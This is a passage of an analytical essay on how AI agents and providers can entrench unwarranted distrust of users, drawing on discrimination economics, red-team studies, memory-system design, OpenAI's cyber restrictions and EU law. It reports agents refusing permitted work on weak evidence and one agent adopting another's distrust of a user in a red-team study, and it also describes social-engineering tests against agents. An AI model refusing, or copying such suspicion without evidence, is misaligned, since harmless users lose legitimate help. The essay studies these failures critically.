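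A biased manager who looked only at his own shifts would see minority cashiers working slowly, but not that they worked faster for other managers, and might take this as proof that he had been right. The chain could also miss the problem. Minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well across the chain. Glover and colleagues suggest this was because it hired minority applicants only if they were better. Biased managers' teams did no worse on average, because most of their cashiers belonged to the majority. A provider that tracked only its users' average experience would be even less likely to notice a problem, since flagged users are only about 1% of the total in the million-user example.

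Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers probably just spent less time with minority cashiers, who then made less effort. Minority cashiers were less likely to remember a biased manager, and cashiers in general worked better under managers they remembered. The biased managers don't seem to have been hostile, since minority cashiers did not report being disliked by them and said these managers gave them cleaning duties less often. The explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because it relies on a later telephone survey that only half the cashiers answered.

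An agent could treat the engineer similarly without refusing her. If it gave her shorter answers and asked fewer follow-up questions, her requests might become shorter and vaguer, with fewer clues to her purpose. No published study appears to have tested whether this happens. Cashiers also depend on their managers for their next contract, so they may react more strongly to coldness than someone who can switch to another assistant.

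### When a bad start ends the learning

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a stove lid, even a cold one. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), by Jerker Denrell and James March, named the hot stove effect after this remark. People and organizations tend to repeat what went well and avoid what went badly. They therefore keep gathering evidence about what they overrated, but stop gathering it about what they underrated, so they take longer to correct underrating.

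A small example shows how this can happen to an agent that starts out even-handed and updates sensibly. Suppose it estimates the chance that a user will behave well by the rule

estimate = (good encounters + 1) / (all encounters + 2)

and deals with the user only while the estimate is at least 0.4. For a new user, the estimate is 1/2. A good first encounter raises it to 2/3. A bad one lowers it to 1/3, so the agent never deals with that user again, and the estimate stays at 1/3 forever.

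If the agent meets 1,000 users who each behave well 90% of the time, about 100 will misbehave in the first encounter and be shut out for good. A later run of bad encounters can also shut a user out, but this adds only about one more. A provider that reviewed the files of the 100 shut out at the first encounter would find misbehavior in every recorded encounter. The files would be accurate, but each would contain only one encounter, and the agent's estimate that these users behave well 33% of the time would be far below the true 90%.

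Misplaced trust, by contrast, corrects itself. A user who behaves well only 30% of the time has a 30% chance of a good first encounter. If that happens, the agent keeps dealing with the user, sees bad conduct and eventually stops. The agent's records therefore show its errors of trust but not its errors of distrust. Someone who judged the agent by those records would conclude that it was too trusting, even if most of its mistakes were errors of distrust.

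A "bad" encounter needn't involve misconduct. The engineer's request for an exploit would count as bad if the monitor flagged it, and a 1% rate of false alarms means that any harmless user's first encounter could be a bad one. An expiry date would eventually give her another chance, but the agent would learn nothing about her in the meantime.

The economist Louis-Pierre Lepage applies the same reasoning to whole groups in *Experience-Based Discrimination*. Employers who are unsure how productive a group is learn by hiring its members. If their first hires disappoint them, they hire fewer people from that group, so they learn less and stay pessimistic, whereas employers whose first hires do unusually well hire more and soon discover that they were too optimistic. Unprejudiced employers can therefore develop a lasting prejudice through bad luck. An agent that generalized from a few early incidents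 involving security engineers could likewise develop a lasting distrust of the whole profession.

In *Humble Trust* (2019), the philosopher Jason D'Cruz challenges the idea that distrust is the safe option. He points out that people who trust too easily usually find out, often painfully, while those who distrust too easily may never learn what they missed, and their coldness can alienate people who would have been reliable. He therefore recommends being skeptical of one's own feelings of trust and distrust, curious about who might respond well to being trusted, and committed to not distrusting people who deserve better.

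A provider might answer that D'Cruz's advice suits friends and neighbors, who mostly risk their own interests when they trust someone. When an agent trusts the wrong user, the harm falls on the owners of the attacked servers. Humility about one's own judgment is also a reason to doubt favorable impressions, since attackers can cultivate them. These are good reasons to limit what the agent risks on a user it doubts, but they don't make its untested suspicions more accurate, so they don't refute D'Cruz's main point.

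### Why more users may not help

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) shows that the problem can persist even when many decision-makers pool their experience. In the paper's model, a long series of firms each hire one worker. Every firm wants the most skilled candidate, has no prejudice and can see the results of all earlier hires. Candidates come from a majority and a minority group that are equally skilled on average. But the firms don't know this, so they learn separately for each group how to predict skill from things like exam results and recommendation letters.

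This is a version of the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the coins between the one that looks best and others that might be better. Each firm in the model hires only once, so it has no reason to experiment for the benefit of later firms and picks the candidate who looks best. If early data happen to make the minority look bad, firms stop hiring from it and get no new data that could correct the error. Komiyama and Noda call this perpetual underestimation.

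The outcome depends on the mix of candidates. When every round has one candidate from each group, the error tends to disappear, because the majority candidate is sometimes so weak that a firm hires the minority candidate despite underrating the group, and everyone learns from the result. Apart from slowly growing factors, the total loss from bad hires then grows with the square root of the number of hires, so a hundred times as many hires lead to about ten times the loss.

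When there is one minority candidate and many majority candidates, at least one majority candidate nearly always looks good enough, so this accidental learning stops. Komiyama and Noda prove that if the number of majority candidates in each round exceeds log₂ N, where N is the number of firms, the chance of perpetual underestimation hardly shrinks as N grows. Under this condition, the expected loss grows almost in proportion to the number of hires. For a million firms, log₂ N is about 20.

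An agent can serve everyone at once, so its users rarely compete the way job candidates do. This doesn't protect the engineer, because a firm may hire an underrated candidate when the others are worse, but an agent that refuses everyone below a fixed threshold never has that reason to make an exception. The model applies more directly when users do compete, such as for a human reviewer's time or a place in a program with wider access.

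The kind of evidence the agent can observe also matters. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which a firm has one task and two workers, one of whom looks very slightly better. If the task is research, the firm learns mostly from successes, because a breakthrough reveals talent. It tries the favorite first, lowers its opinion of that worker when no breakthrough comes, and soon treats both workers alike. If the task is guarding a building at night, the firm learns mostly from failures. As long as nothing goes wrong, the favorite's reputation improves and the other worker never gets a turn, so a tiny initial difference leads to very different careers.

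Safety monitoring resembles guarding a building, because it records apparent misuse but not uneventful sessions. If a provider had few places for trusted users, people with clean records would keep theirs, while the engineer, with one flag on her record, would still be waiting for one. Onuchic notes that the firm would choose to learn from good news if it could. A provider can partly do so by storing favorable evidence, such as a repair that the engineer completed with the agent's help.

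Even under a fair rating system, distrust of a group can sustain itself. In a model by Che, Kim and Zhong, which Onuchic also describes, an online marketplace rates sellers by the same rule regardless of group, but it gets new information only when someone buys. If buyers avoid one group, the marketplace collects less information about its members, so a good rating is weaker evidence about them and buyers continue to avoid them. Similarly, a user whose requests an AI agent seldom carries out has few chances to build a good history.

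### One agent's warning to another

Agents that share a chat channel can pick up suspicions from each other as well as from their own encounters with users. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) reports an example. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had persistent memory, email accounts and control of their own computers. Two of the agents, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same owner.

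A researcher named Natalie asked each agent separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner later reminded them to handle their email, both agents posted summaries of their recent activity in the shared channel. Doug then warned Mira that Natalie was following a pattern of starting a friendly conversation about research, asking for a list of files and then asking the agent to move some. Doug called this social engineering, or manipulating someone into giving away access. Mira asked for the owner's guidance, but then agreed with Doug and posted that it would stop complying with file requests from Natalie.

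Doug's suspicion may well have been right. The researchers were there to probe the agents, Natalie had no authority over either of them, and her requests did follow the pattern. Shapira and colleagues present the exchange as an example of agents making each other more robust. They also found no lasting entry about the new policy in Mira's memory files, so the policy might not have affected how Mira treated Natalie the next day. The case shows that one agent's distrust can change another's stated policy, but not that the change lasts.

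If such a warning lasted, it could easily look like stronger evidence than it was. Mira had dealt with Natalie directly, apparently without harm, and then replaced its own judgment with Doug's. A third agent that read both records would find two agents wary of her, although Mira had only copied Doug and added no new evidence.

In another test, a researcher named Gabriele emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner. He wrote that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and chat accounts and that the agents should stop obeying instructions from them. Both agents recognized the trick and refused. This time the suspicion was correct, but Shapira and colleagues criticize how the agents supported it. The agents asked the owner's chat account whether it was genuine, and it replied that it was. An impostor in control of the account would have given the same answer. Each agent then treated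 the other's agreement as confirmation, although both relied on that reply.

Gabriele also offered other proof, including a photograph and answers to questions only the owner could answer, but the agents rejected all of it. Doug objected that "you're offering authentication methods you control." Shapira and colleagues consider this sound reasoning, but point out that an owner who really has lost access then has no way to regain the agents' trust. In Coate and Loury's terms, the standard is so high that preparing to meet it is pointless. The agents also learn nothing from asking for proof if no answer could change what they do. A solution would need evidence that neither side controls, such as confirmation from someone the owner had named in advance.

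Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures can happen, so their cases don't indicate how often they do. They also let untrusted people talk to the agents directly, against the advice of the agent software's makers. A commercial provider would probably set up its agents more carefully.

### Entries that gain weight through use

A memory system can entrench a suspicion even without a second agent. Some systems rank entries by how useful they have proved as well as by their similarity to the current request. *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system and warns that it may retrieve biased or harmful entries more often if they keep turning up in answers that seem successful.

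The system's design shows how this could happen. After each answer, the system estimates how much each retrieved entry contributed from the share of the entry's words that appear in the answer. It then raises the entry's importance based on that share and how highly the entry ranked. When the system has to judge its own answers, it raises importance only if the language model was confident. The next time it retrieves the entry, it multiplies the entry's similarity score by its importance.

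Suppose the agent tells the engineer, "I can't help with this because you previously asked for a working exploit." The refusal repeats words from her entry, so the entry's importance rises. If each such answer adds 0.05 to an importance that started at zero, ten of them raise it to 0.5. If the entry's similarity is 0.5, it then scores 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, leaving out smaller terms. Although nothing has happened to make the old entry more accurate or relevant, it now ranks above a new entry with a similarity of 0.7, which might record her manager's instructions.

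An entry's importance never goes down in this system. Anand and colleagues tried letting it fade, but the system then found 4.6 to 5.9 percentage points less of the evidence needed for questions that combine several memories, because an entry can go unused for many sessions before it matters. They instead gave a bonus to entries the system had rarely retrieved. Without the bonus, learning from use improved retrieval by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. With it, the improvement was 1.13 points when the system judged its own answers without a confidence check. They didn't directly test the difference between these two figures.

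The warning about biased entries is an inference from the system's design, not an experimental result. Anand and colleagues measured whether their system found the right facts in long conversations, not whether it treated anyone unfairly. They recommend that providers audit the most important entries and let users delete entries. In the engineer's case, an audit should also check whether the agent's own refusals increased the weight of her entry.

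### Letting some flagged users through

An agent can escape a learning trap most directly by helping some of the people it would otherwise turn away. Suppose an agent refuses 1,000 requests a week from one class of flagged users because it estimates that 30% of those users are dangerous. The provider could choose 50 of them at random and let the agent help them under safeguards. For instance, the agent might run its script only in an isolated test environment while a human reviews the results.

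If the estimate of 30% is right, about 15 of the 50 users will be dangerous, whereas if the true share is 1%, there will probably be one or none. The two are easy to tell apart, since a true share of 30% would produce three or fewer dangerous users in only about one in 30,000 random samples of 50. Even if the reviewers recognized just half of the dangerous users, they could expect to find seven or eight if the share were 30% and hardly any if it were 1%. The 50 have to be chosen at random, because if the agent picked those who looked safest, finding few dangerous users among them would be weak evidence about the rest.

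The test can cause a net loss. As in the earlier examples, assume a refusal does 20 units of harm to a harmless user and prevents 100 units of harm by a dangerous one. Suppose each review counts as a loss of 30 units and the safeguards reduce the harm from a dangerous user to 10. If the suspicion is correct, the reviews add up to a loss of 1,500 units and the 15 dangerous users do 150 units of harm, while the 35 harmless users are spared 700. The provider then confirms its suspicion at a net loss of 950 units. But if the true share of dangerous users is only 1%, the weekly refusals have been doing 19,800 units of harm to harmless users to prevent 1,000, and ending them would make up for the test's losses within days.

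The calculation works only where safeguards can contain the damage. No provider should let through a random share of suspicious requests for help with a mass-casualty weapon, because a single mistake could outweigh everything the provider learned. A provider could still have experts examine a sample of the refused conversations, although this would reveal less about what the users would have done.

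Attackers could also exploit the lottery. If each refused request had a 5% chance of going through, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The provider should draw once per user instead of once per request, but this fails if people can easily open new accounts. The lottery also treats equally harmless users differently by chance. This is easier to defend than shutting them all out, if the provider acts on what it learns.

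A more targeted approach gives extra chances to the people the agent knows least about. Komiyama and Noda study a subsidy that leads firms to judge each candidate by the most favorable estimate consistent with the data. The subsidy is large for a group with few past hires and shrinks as evidence accumulates. Suppose the agent with a threshold of 0.4 judged each user by the highest rate of good conduct that would still give at least a 5% chance of a record as bad as theirs. After one bad encounter, that rate is 0.95. If every encounter is bad, it falls below 0.4 only after the sixth. One in a million users who behave well 90% of the time would start with six bad encounters. The drawback is that a user who always misbehaves gets six chances instead of one.

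The extra chances can be temporary, since Komiyama and Noda show that a subsidy can stop once firms have enough data about the minority to keep learning through ordinary hiring. They are less enthusiastic about the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate for each opening. It gives underrated candidates a chance to show their ability, but it can also take an interview away from a better majority candidate. This objection is weaker for AI providers, because an agent can hear the engineer out without turning anyone else away.

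Random checks don't end a self-fulfilling prophecy, and careless ones make it slightly worse. Coate and Loury warn that if employers have to promote workers they still think poorly of, they may promote even those who fail the test, which weakens workers' incentive to qualify. In the pessimistic outcome of the earlier table, verifying is worth 0.4 to a user. If the agent approved 5% of the users it would otherwise refuse, verified or not, verifying would be worth only 0.38.

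Approving a share of the unclear cases and none of the clear failures works better. If the agent approved 30% of unclear cases, a verified user would succeed 58% of the time and an unverified one 6%. Verifying would then be worth 0.52, so 52% of users would do it. Once more than half do, approving every unclear case becomes the provider's best policy, and the share of verified users climbs to 80%. The provider would lose about 0.04 units per user until users responded, then gain 0.52 units more per user than before the change. But it has to announce the policy, because the engineer has no reason to spend an hour verifying who she is unless she knows about the chance of approval.

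## Which restrictions a suspicion can justify, and how a user can contest them

An agent that suspects the engineer has many options between writing her script and closing her account. The table lists eight responses, ordered roughly by how much they would burden a harmless user. The last column gives evidence that people holding any of the four positions could accept.

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Evidence all four positions could accept |
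|---|---|---|
| Closer attention | Less privacy | A recent flag for something the user did |
| Clarifying question | A minute and some irritation | A recent flag on a related subject |
| Partial help | Part of the task left undone | The same, if one part of the request is clearly riskier than the rest |
| Identity check | Time, money and personal documents | A recent flag, or signs that someone else is using the account |
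| Weaker model | Worse answers | Several recent flags with different causes |
| Refusal | Lost work | Evidence that this request serves an attack |
| Suspension | All work with the agent stops | Recent misconduct that a person has confirmed |
| Report to the authorities | An investigation that the provider can't undo | Specific evidence of a serious threat to others, which a person has confirmed |

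How severe a restriction is varies from person to person. An identity check takes most people a few minutes, but for someone without a passport it can amount to a refusal.

### From closer attention to a police report

The positions disagree least about closer monitoring. To justify it, people who would act on the record need only a flag that raises the probability of danger. Those who demand individualized evidence can usually accept monitoring because it doesn't yet treat anyone as guilty. But Jorgensen's condition that people must be able to foresee and avoid what counts against them would protect the colleague who works at night from monitoring.

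Monitoring can still mislead the provider. Suppose a reviewer would raise a concern about 2% of any security worker's sessions. If the provider reviews 5% of most users' sessions but all of the engineer's, then for the same number of sessions it will record 20 times as many concerns about her as about a typical security worker, even though her conduct is no different. The provider should therefore divide the number of concerns by the number of sessions reviewed.

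All four positions can also accept asking the engineer a neutral question. Her 8.3% chance of being dangerous exceeds the 2% threshold, her answer is evidence about her in particular, and asking leaves the matter open. People who would let the record expire add only that the questions must eventually stop.

Partial help and identity checks address different doubts. If the agent doubts what the engineer will do with the script, it can write one that covers only servers she has shown to be her company's. If it doubts who is typing, as it might with her colleague, an identity check would expose an intruder in a stolen account. The check can be reasonable even though the evidence against him is only statistical, because it replaces that evidence with evidence about him specifically, but it won't show what he wants the script for.

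Moving a user to a weaker model can affect far more than the suspicious request. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's guide to OpenAI's coding tool Codex, reports that OpenAI sent suspicious requests to a model less skilled in cybersecurity, and that repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to that model. OpenAI has also let users skip the wait for an extra safety check by retrying with a faster, less capable model.

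Even people who would act on the record have little reason to give the engineer a worse birthday poem, since that prevents no harm. They could defend a broad downgrade if attackers were splitting their projects into pieces that the provider couldn't recognize as parts of an attack. People who hold the other three positions would want the downgrade to cover only technical work and to end soon.

The positions disagree most about refusals. In the earlier example, the decision rule favors refusing once the probability of danger reaches 27.5%, whatever the evidence. Someone who demands individualized evidence would still want a reason to think this version list is for an attack. Defenders of moral encroachment could allow the refusal if the agent leaves open whether the user is an attacker. If the evidence were a record of a five-year-old break-in, people who think such records should expire would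 object to using it at all.

The option of a temporary suspension makes closing an account harder to justify. In the earlier example, a refusal did 20 units of harm to a harmless user and averted 100 units of harm from a harmful one, while closing the account did 1,000 and averted 200. Suppose a seven-day suspension does 100 and averts 140. Suspending becomes better than refusing when the probability that the user is harmful exceeds 66.7%, and closing the account becomes best only above 93.75%, up from 90.7% without the option to suspend. The probability after one ambiguous flag is far below both thresholds.

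Reporting a user to the police may save lives, but it can do great damage if the user is harmless. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10 million users are planning a deadly attack. A monitor flags nine of them, along with 0.1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 harmless people. If the provider reported everyone flagged, it would report about 1,100 harmless people for each attacker. Now suppose reviewers first read the flagged conversations and clear 99% of the harmless users, but also mistakenly clear one attacker. About 108 people would remain, of whom eight, or 7.4%, would be attackers.

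With lives at stake, the decision rule could support reporting all 108 people. The reviewers have also read what each person wrote, which partly meets the demand for individualized evidence. A defender of moral encroachment would want the report to include those words and the reviewers' doubts, without calling anyone an attacker. People who would let the record expire would worry mainly that the provider can't erase a police file.

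### Letting memory decide when to ask

*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a small language model, Safety Sentry, that checks each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. The model reads the task, the earlier steps, the proposed action and a memory entry about the user. Its output is an instruction to execute the action, ask the user or refuse.

Chen and colleagues reserved refusal for actions that are unacceptable whatever the user intends, such as leaking internal data or destroying audit logs. The model should ask when an action could be acceptable but its target, authorization or consequences are unclear.

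Safety Sentry gives each option a probability: p_E for executing, p_A for asking and p_R for refusing. If p_R is the largest, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

q = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

and executes the action only if q reaches a threshold τ. Suppose p_E is 0.54, p_A is 0.36 and p_R is 0.10. Then q is 0.6, so the model executes the action if τ is 0.5 but asks if τ is 0.68, the setting in the main test. The best balance between asking too often and too rarely came at 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a system that handles support tickets.

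A provider could adapt this design by raising τ for flagged users. The engineer would then get more questions but not more refusals, because τ doesn't affect the first step. That would suit people who demand individualized evidence, but those who would act on the record could object that a proven attacker should sometimes be refused when a stranger would only be questioned.

Safety Sentry chose correctly in 91.0% of 1,436 test cases, compared with 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training for the task. Chen and colleagues also compared pairs of cases in which adding a memory changed the right answer. Safety Sentry scored 88.4% without the memory and 87.0% with it, while Opus fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. A capable general model can do much worse when the right decision depends on what it remembers about a user.

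Another test used 100 cases and varied the quality of the memory. Accuracy was again 87.0% with clear memories but fell to 81.0% when memories contained conflicting or outdated permissions. Safety Sentry asked needlessly in 16% of the cases where it should have acted, up from 10%, and acted in 12% of the cases where it should have asked, up from 5.7%. The size of the drop is uncertain because the test was small and Chen and colleagues had to relabel cases, since changing a memory can change the right answer.

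The memories in these tests mostly described preferences, such as wanting to confirm every irreversible change, and none recorded suspected misconduct. The results show that a model can learn to use memory for decisions like these, but not how accurately it would judge the engineer from her flag.

### How people react to a refusal

The wording of a restriction also affects how much it burdens a user. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States judge 3,840 chatbot replies. Before each reply, participants read a question and either a harmless or a malicious reason for asking it, and took the point of view of the person asking. The chatbot then gave full help, partial help, a suggestion of a safer topic, a refusal with reasons or a flat refusal.

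Participants liked full help best, even when they were playing someone malicious. Partial help came second, lowering ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals with reasons came third, slightly ahead of suggestions of a safer topic, especially on transparency. Participants' reactions depended much more on whether the reply matched their expectations than on the motive they had been given.

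The partial help in this study was deliberately vague and came with no notice that anything had been left out. People may like that kind of help, but it could be dangerous for the engineer. If the agent wrote a script that skipped some servers without telling her, she might leave them without the update, and she couldn't contest a restriction she didn't know about.

The agent should therefore tell her what it has left out. People may like partial help less when they are told it is partial, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test this. In the closest option they tested, the assistant openly declined the request and suggested a safer topic, which got worse ratings. Their participants also played roles in single exchanges, so the study doesn't show how someone reacts when an assistant treats them warily every week.

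### How OpenAI suspends access

OpenAI combines several of these responses in its API, which lets businesses build its models into their own software. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, automated systems look for suspicious activity by users of the models that are most skilled at cybersecurity. If activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may suspend access to the model while it reviews the case, and further requests return an error. The company acknowledges that it may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work.

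Who loses access depends on whether the business sends a safety identifier for each user. Suppose the engineer and 39 colleagues use an agent that their company built on the API. If the company sends no identifiers, OpenAI could cut off all 40 of them because of her requests. If it sends one for each person, OpenAI can suspend her alone, after human review and warnings. A suspension lasts seven days, and anyone who needs access sooner can appeal through OpenAI's support team.

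Suspending only the suspected user is much easier to defend, because the 39 colleagues did nothing to justify losing access. But it requires a stable record of what each person does. OpenAI doesn't require businesses to send user identifiers, and it recommends that those that do scramble usernames or email addresses first, so that it doesn't learn who the users are. An employee may therefore lose access because of someone else's conduct if her employer chose not to send identifiers.

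The human review and the warnings partly meet the demand for individualized evidence, and the seven-day period suits people who think the record should expire. But OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds or promise to decide appeals by a deadline. An answer on the eighth day would come too late for someone with an urgent repair. The flag that led to the suspension may also remain after the suspension ends.

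OpenAI has been stricter about biology and chemistry. Under the rules for GPT-5 in OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a high-confidence violation blocks a user's identifier from all future requests, and OpenAI can't unblock it. The danger of a biological weapon can justify acting on less evidence, but it doesn't justify keeping a researcher blocked after the company has established that she is harmless.

### Earning trust through verification

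A user can prove who she is instead of waiting for a flag to fade. For example, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak, with two levels. Under Daybreak Blue, some general models refuse fewer requests for defensive work, such as checking that an update fixes a flaw. Daybreak Red covers riskier authorized work, including writing exploits to demonstrate a flaw, and gives access to specialized models.

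Blue would suit the engineer's work on the update, though it wouldn't reduce refusals by OpenAI's newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. The exploit her manager wanted belongs under Red, which individuals can't apply for, so her company would have to apply. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI may verify the business before deciding whether it is eligible.

Individuals who want Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it doesn't offer the required security settings on enterprise-managed accounts. If the engineer's company manages her account and hasn't applied, she can't qualify on that account by herself.

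These rules exclude a 17-year-old who competes in cyber defense contests, an independent researcher who demonstrates flaws for a living and anyone who can't produce acceptable documents. OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which probably favors people with established reputations. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, critical infrastructure organizations and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidies but doesn't guarantee them.

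A failed verification is hard to challenge. OpenAI's support team can't override the result or give details of the checks behind it, though some applicants can try again. OpenAI has admitted that its own technical error removed access from some Blue users. It told them to reapply but didn't guarantee they would regain access.

Verification can also increase suspicion of people who don't have it. Suppose 10,000 users ask for help testing exploits, and 100 of them are dangerous. If 8,000 harmless users verify themselves and none of the dangerous ones do, the dangerous share of the remaining 2,000 rises from 1% to 5%. That exceeds the 2% threshold for asking a question, even though the 1,900 harmless people who remain have done nothing new. A provider should therefore treat missing verification as weak evidence and let people who can't meet its requirements submit other proof, such as a letter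 from an employer it can contact.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that score people over a period of time based on their social behavior or personal characteristics. It applies when the score leads to unfavorable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate to the behavior, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.

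The EU amended the Act in 2026 but kept its original test for social scoring. The amendments took effect on July 27, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that they add a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of people, and leave the law's main provisions in place.

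An agent that asks the engineer about a version list because she recently requested an exploit would probably pass this test. Both requests concern the same kind of work, and a question is a mild response. A single flag may not count as a score at all. The provider would be much more likely to fail the test if it combined her flags into a running score and sold it to her bank. Giving her a weaker model for every subject could also be disproportionate to one ambiguous request.

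Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

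Asking the engineer about the script wouldn't have a significant enough effect, and refusing one request probably wouldn't either, but closing an account she needs for her job might. The human intervention also has to be genuine. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and found that the human role in those decisions was little more than symbolic.

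The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 prevents companies from avoiding Article 22 by splitting a decision between them. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman could have sought an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

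The same reasoning could apply if a security company calculated the engineer's risk score and her agent's provider closed accounts whenever the score was high. She could then complain to the security company. SCHUFA would be of little help if the score only led the agent to ask her a question, because the effect on her would be too small.

Other GDPR rights apply even when the effects on a person are small. People can have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement. The engineer can't have "asked for a working exploit" corrected, because she did ask for one, but she can argue that the entry is incomplete without her question about her own company's network. If the entry calls her "interested in attacking systems", she can dispute its accuracy, and the provider must generally stop using the disputed data while it checks.

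She can demand that the provider erase the entry if it no longer needs the entry for the purpose it collected it for, or if she objects and the provider has no overriding reason to keep it. Security can be such a reason, though it gets weaker as the flag gets older. In a second judgment on the same day, the Court of Justice ruled that credit agencies can't keep records of a discharged insolvency longer than the public register does. SCHUFA had kept them for three years, while Germany's public register kept them for six months. No public register of AI flags exists, so this ruling sets no deadline for erasing the engineer's entry.

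Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a change that EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise among the member states appeared to drop the change, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed that. The member states agreed on their position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

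White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. According to LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), campaigners were still appealing to lawmakers on November 19. Until the EU adopts a change, the existing Article 22 applies.

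### Telling users why

A user can't correct a mistake if she doesn't know what it is. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who was building a web page editor complains that the warning didn't identify the activity behind it. *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* asks which prompt caused a similar warning and what to avoid in future. Vaughan, in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), collects developers' reports that ordinary words such as "token" and "sync" set off flags, which then affected unrelated sessions. These accounts are one-sided and don't show how common such mistakes are.

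Explaining a flag can teach attackers what to avoid, as publishing a behavioral fingerprint would. An attacker could open several accounts, phrase the same request differently in each, and use the explanations to work out what triggers a flag.

But a harmless user mostly needs information that an attacker already has. The provider could tell the engineer that it restricted her because she asked for a working exploit on Monday, and that the restriction covers attack code until a certain date. It could also tell her that she can reply with proof of authorization. It needn't disclose which words triggered the monitor, how much each counted or how close she came to the threshold. An attacker who got the same notice would learn that the provider had flagged his request, which a refusal or error message would already have suggested.

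This partial disclosure works less well when the provider is monitoring an account more closely, since an attacker who learns of the monitoring may move to another account. If an intruder has taken over the account, the notice could also go to the intruder. The provider can reasonably wait in such cases, but it should tell the user once the investigation ends or it imposes a restriction she would notice.

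Some evidence has to stay secret even then, such as a typing rhythm that the colleague shares with known intruders, but an independent reviewer could examine it. EU law already has a similar procedure for trade secrets. In 2025, the Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that people can demand an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach such a decision. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

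A reviewer alone isn't enough, because only the engineer can supply her manager's instructions, and she won't know to send them unless someone tells her what the problem is. Reviews can also take longer than a seven-day suspension, so they are most useful for permanent bans and for checking whether a provider's monitor is fair in general.

A reviewer who checks the monitor shouldn't rely only on appeals. Suppose a provider suspends 200 users for a week, 40 of them appeal, and 30 win. Those 30 are 75% of the appeals but only 15% of the suspensions, and neither figure is a reliable estimate of the error rate, because attackers have little reason to appeal and some harmless users will just wait out the week. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the 160 who didn't appeal. If 10 of 40 sampled suspensions were mistakes, the provider could estimate that it had wrongly suspended about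 40 of the 160, or about 70 users including the 30 who won their appeals.
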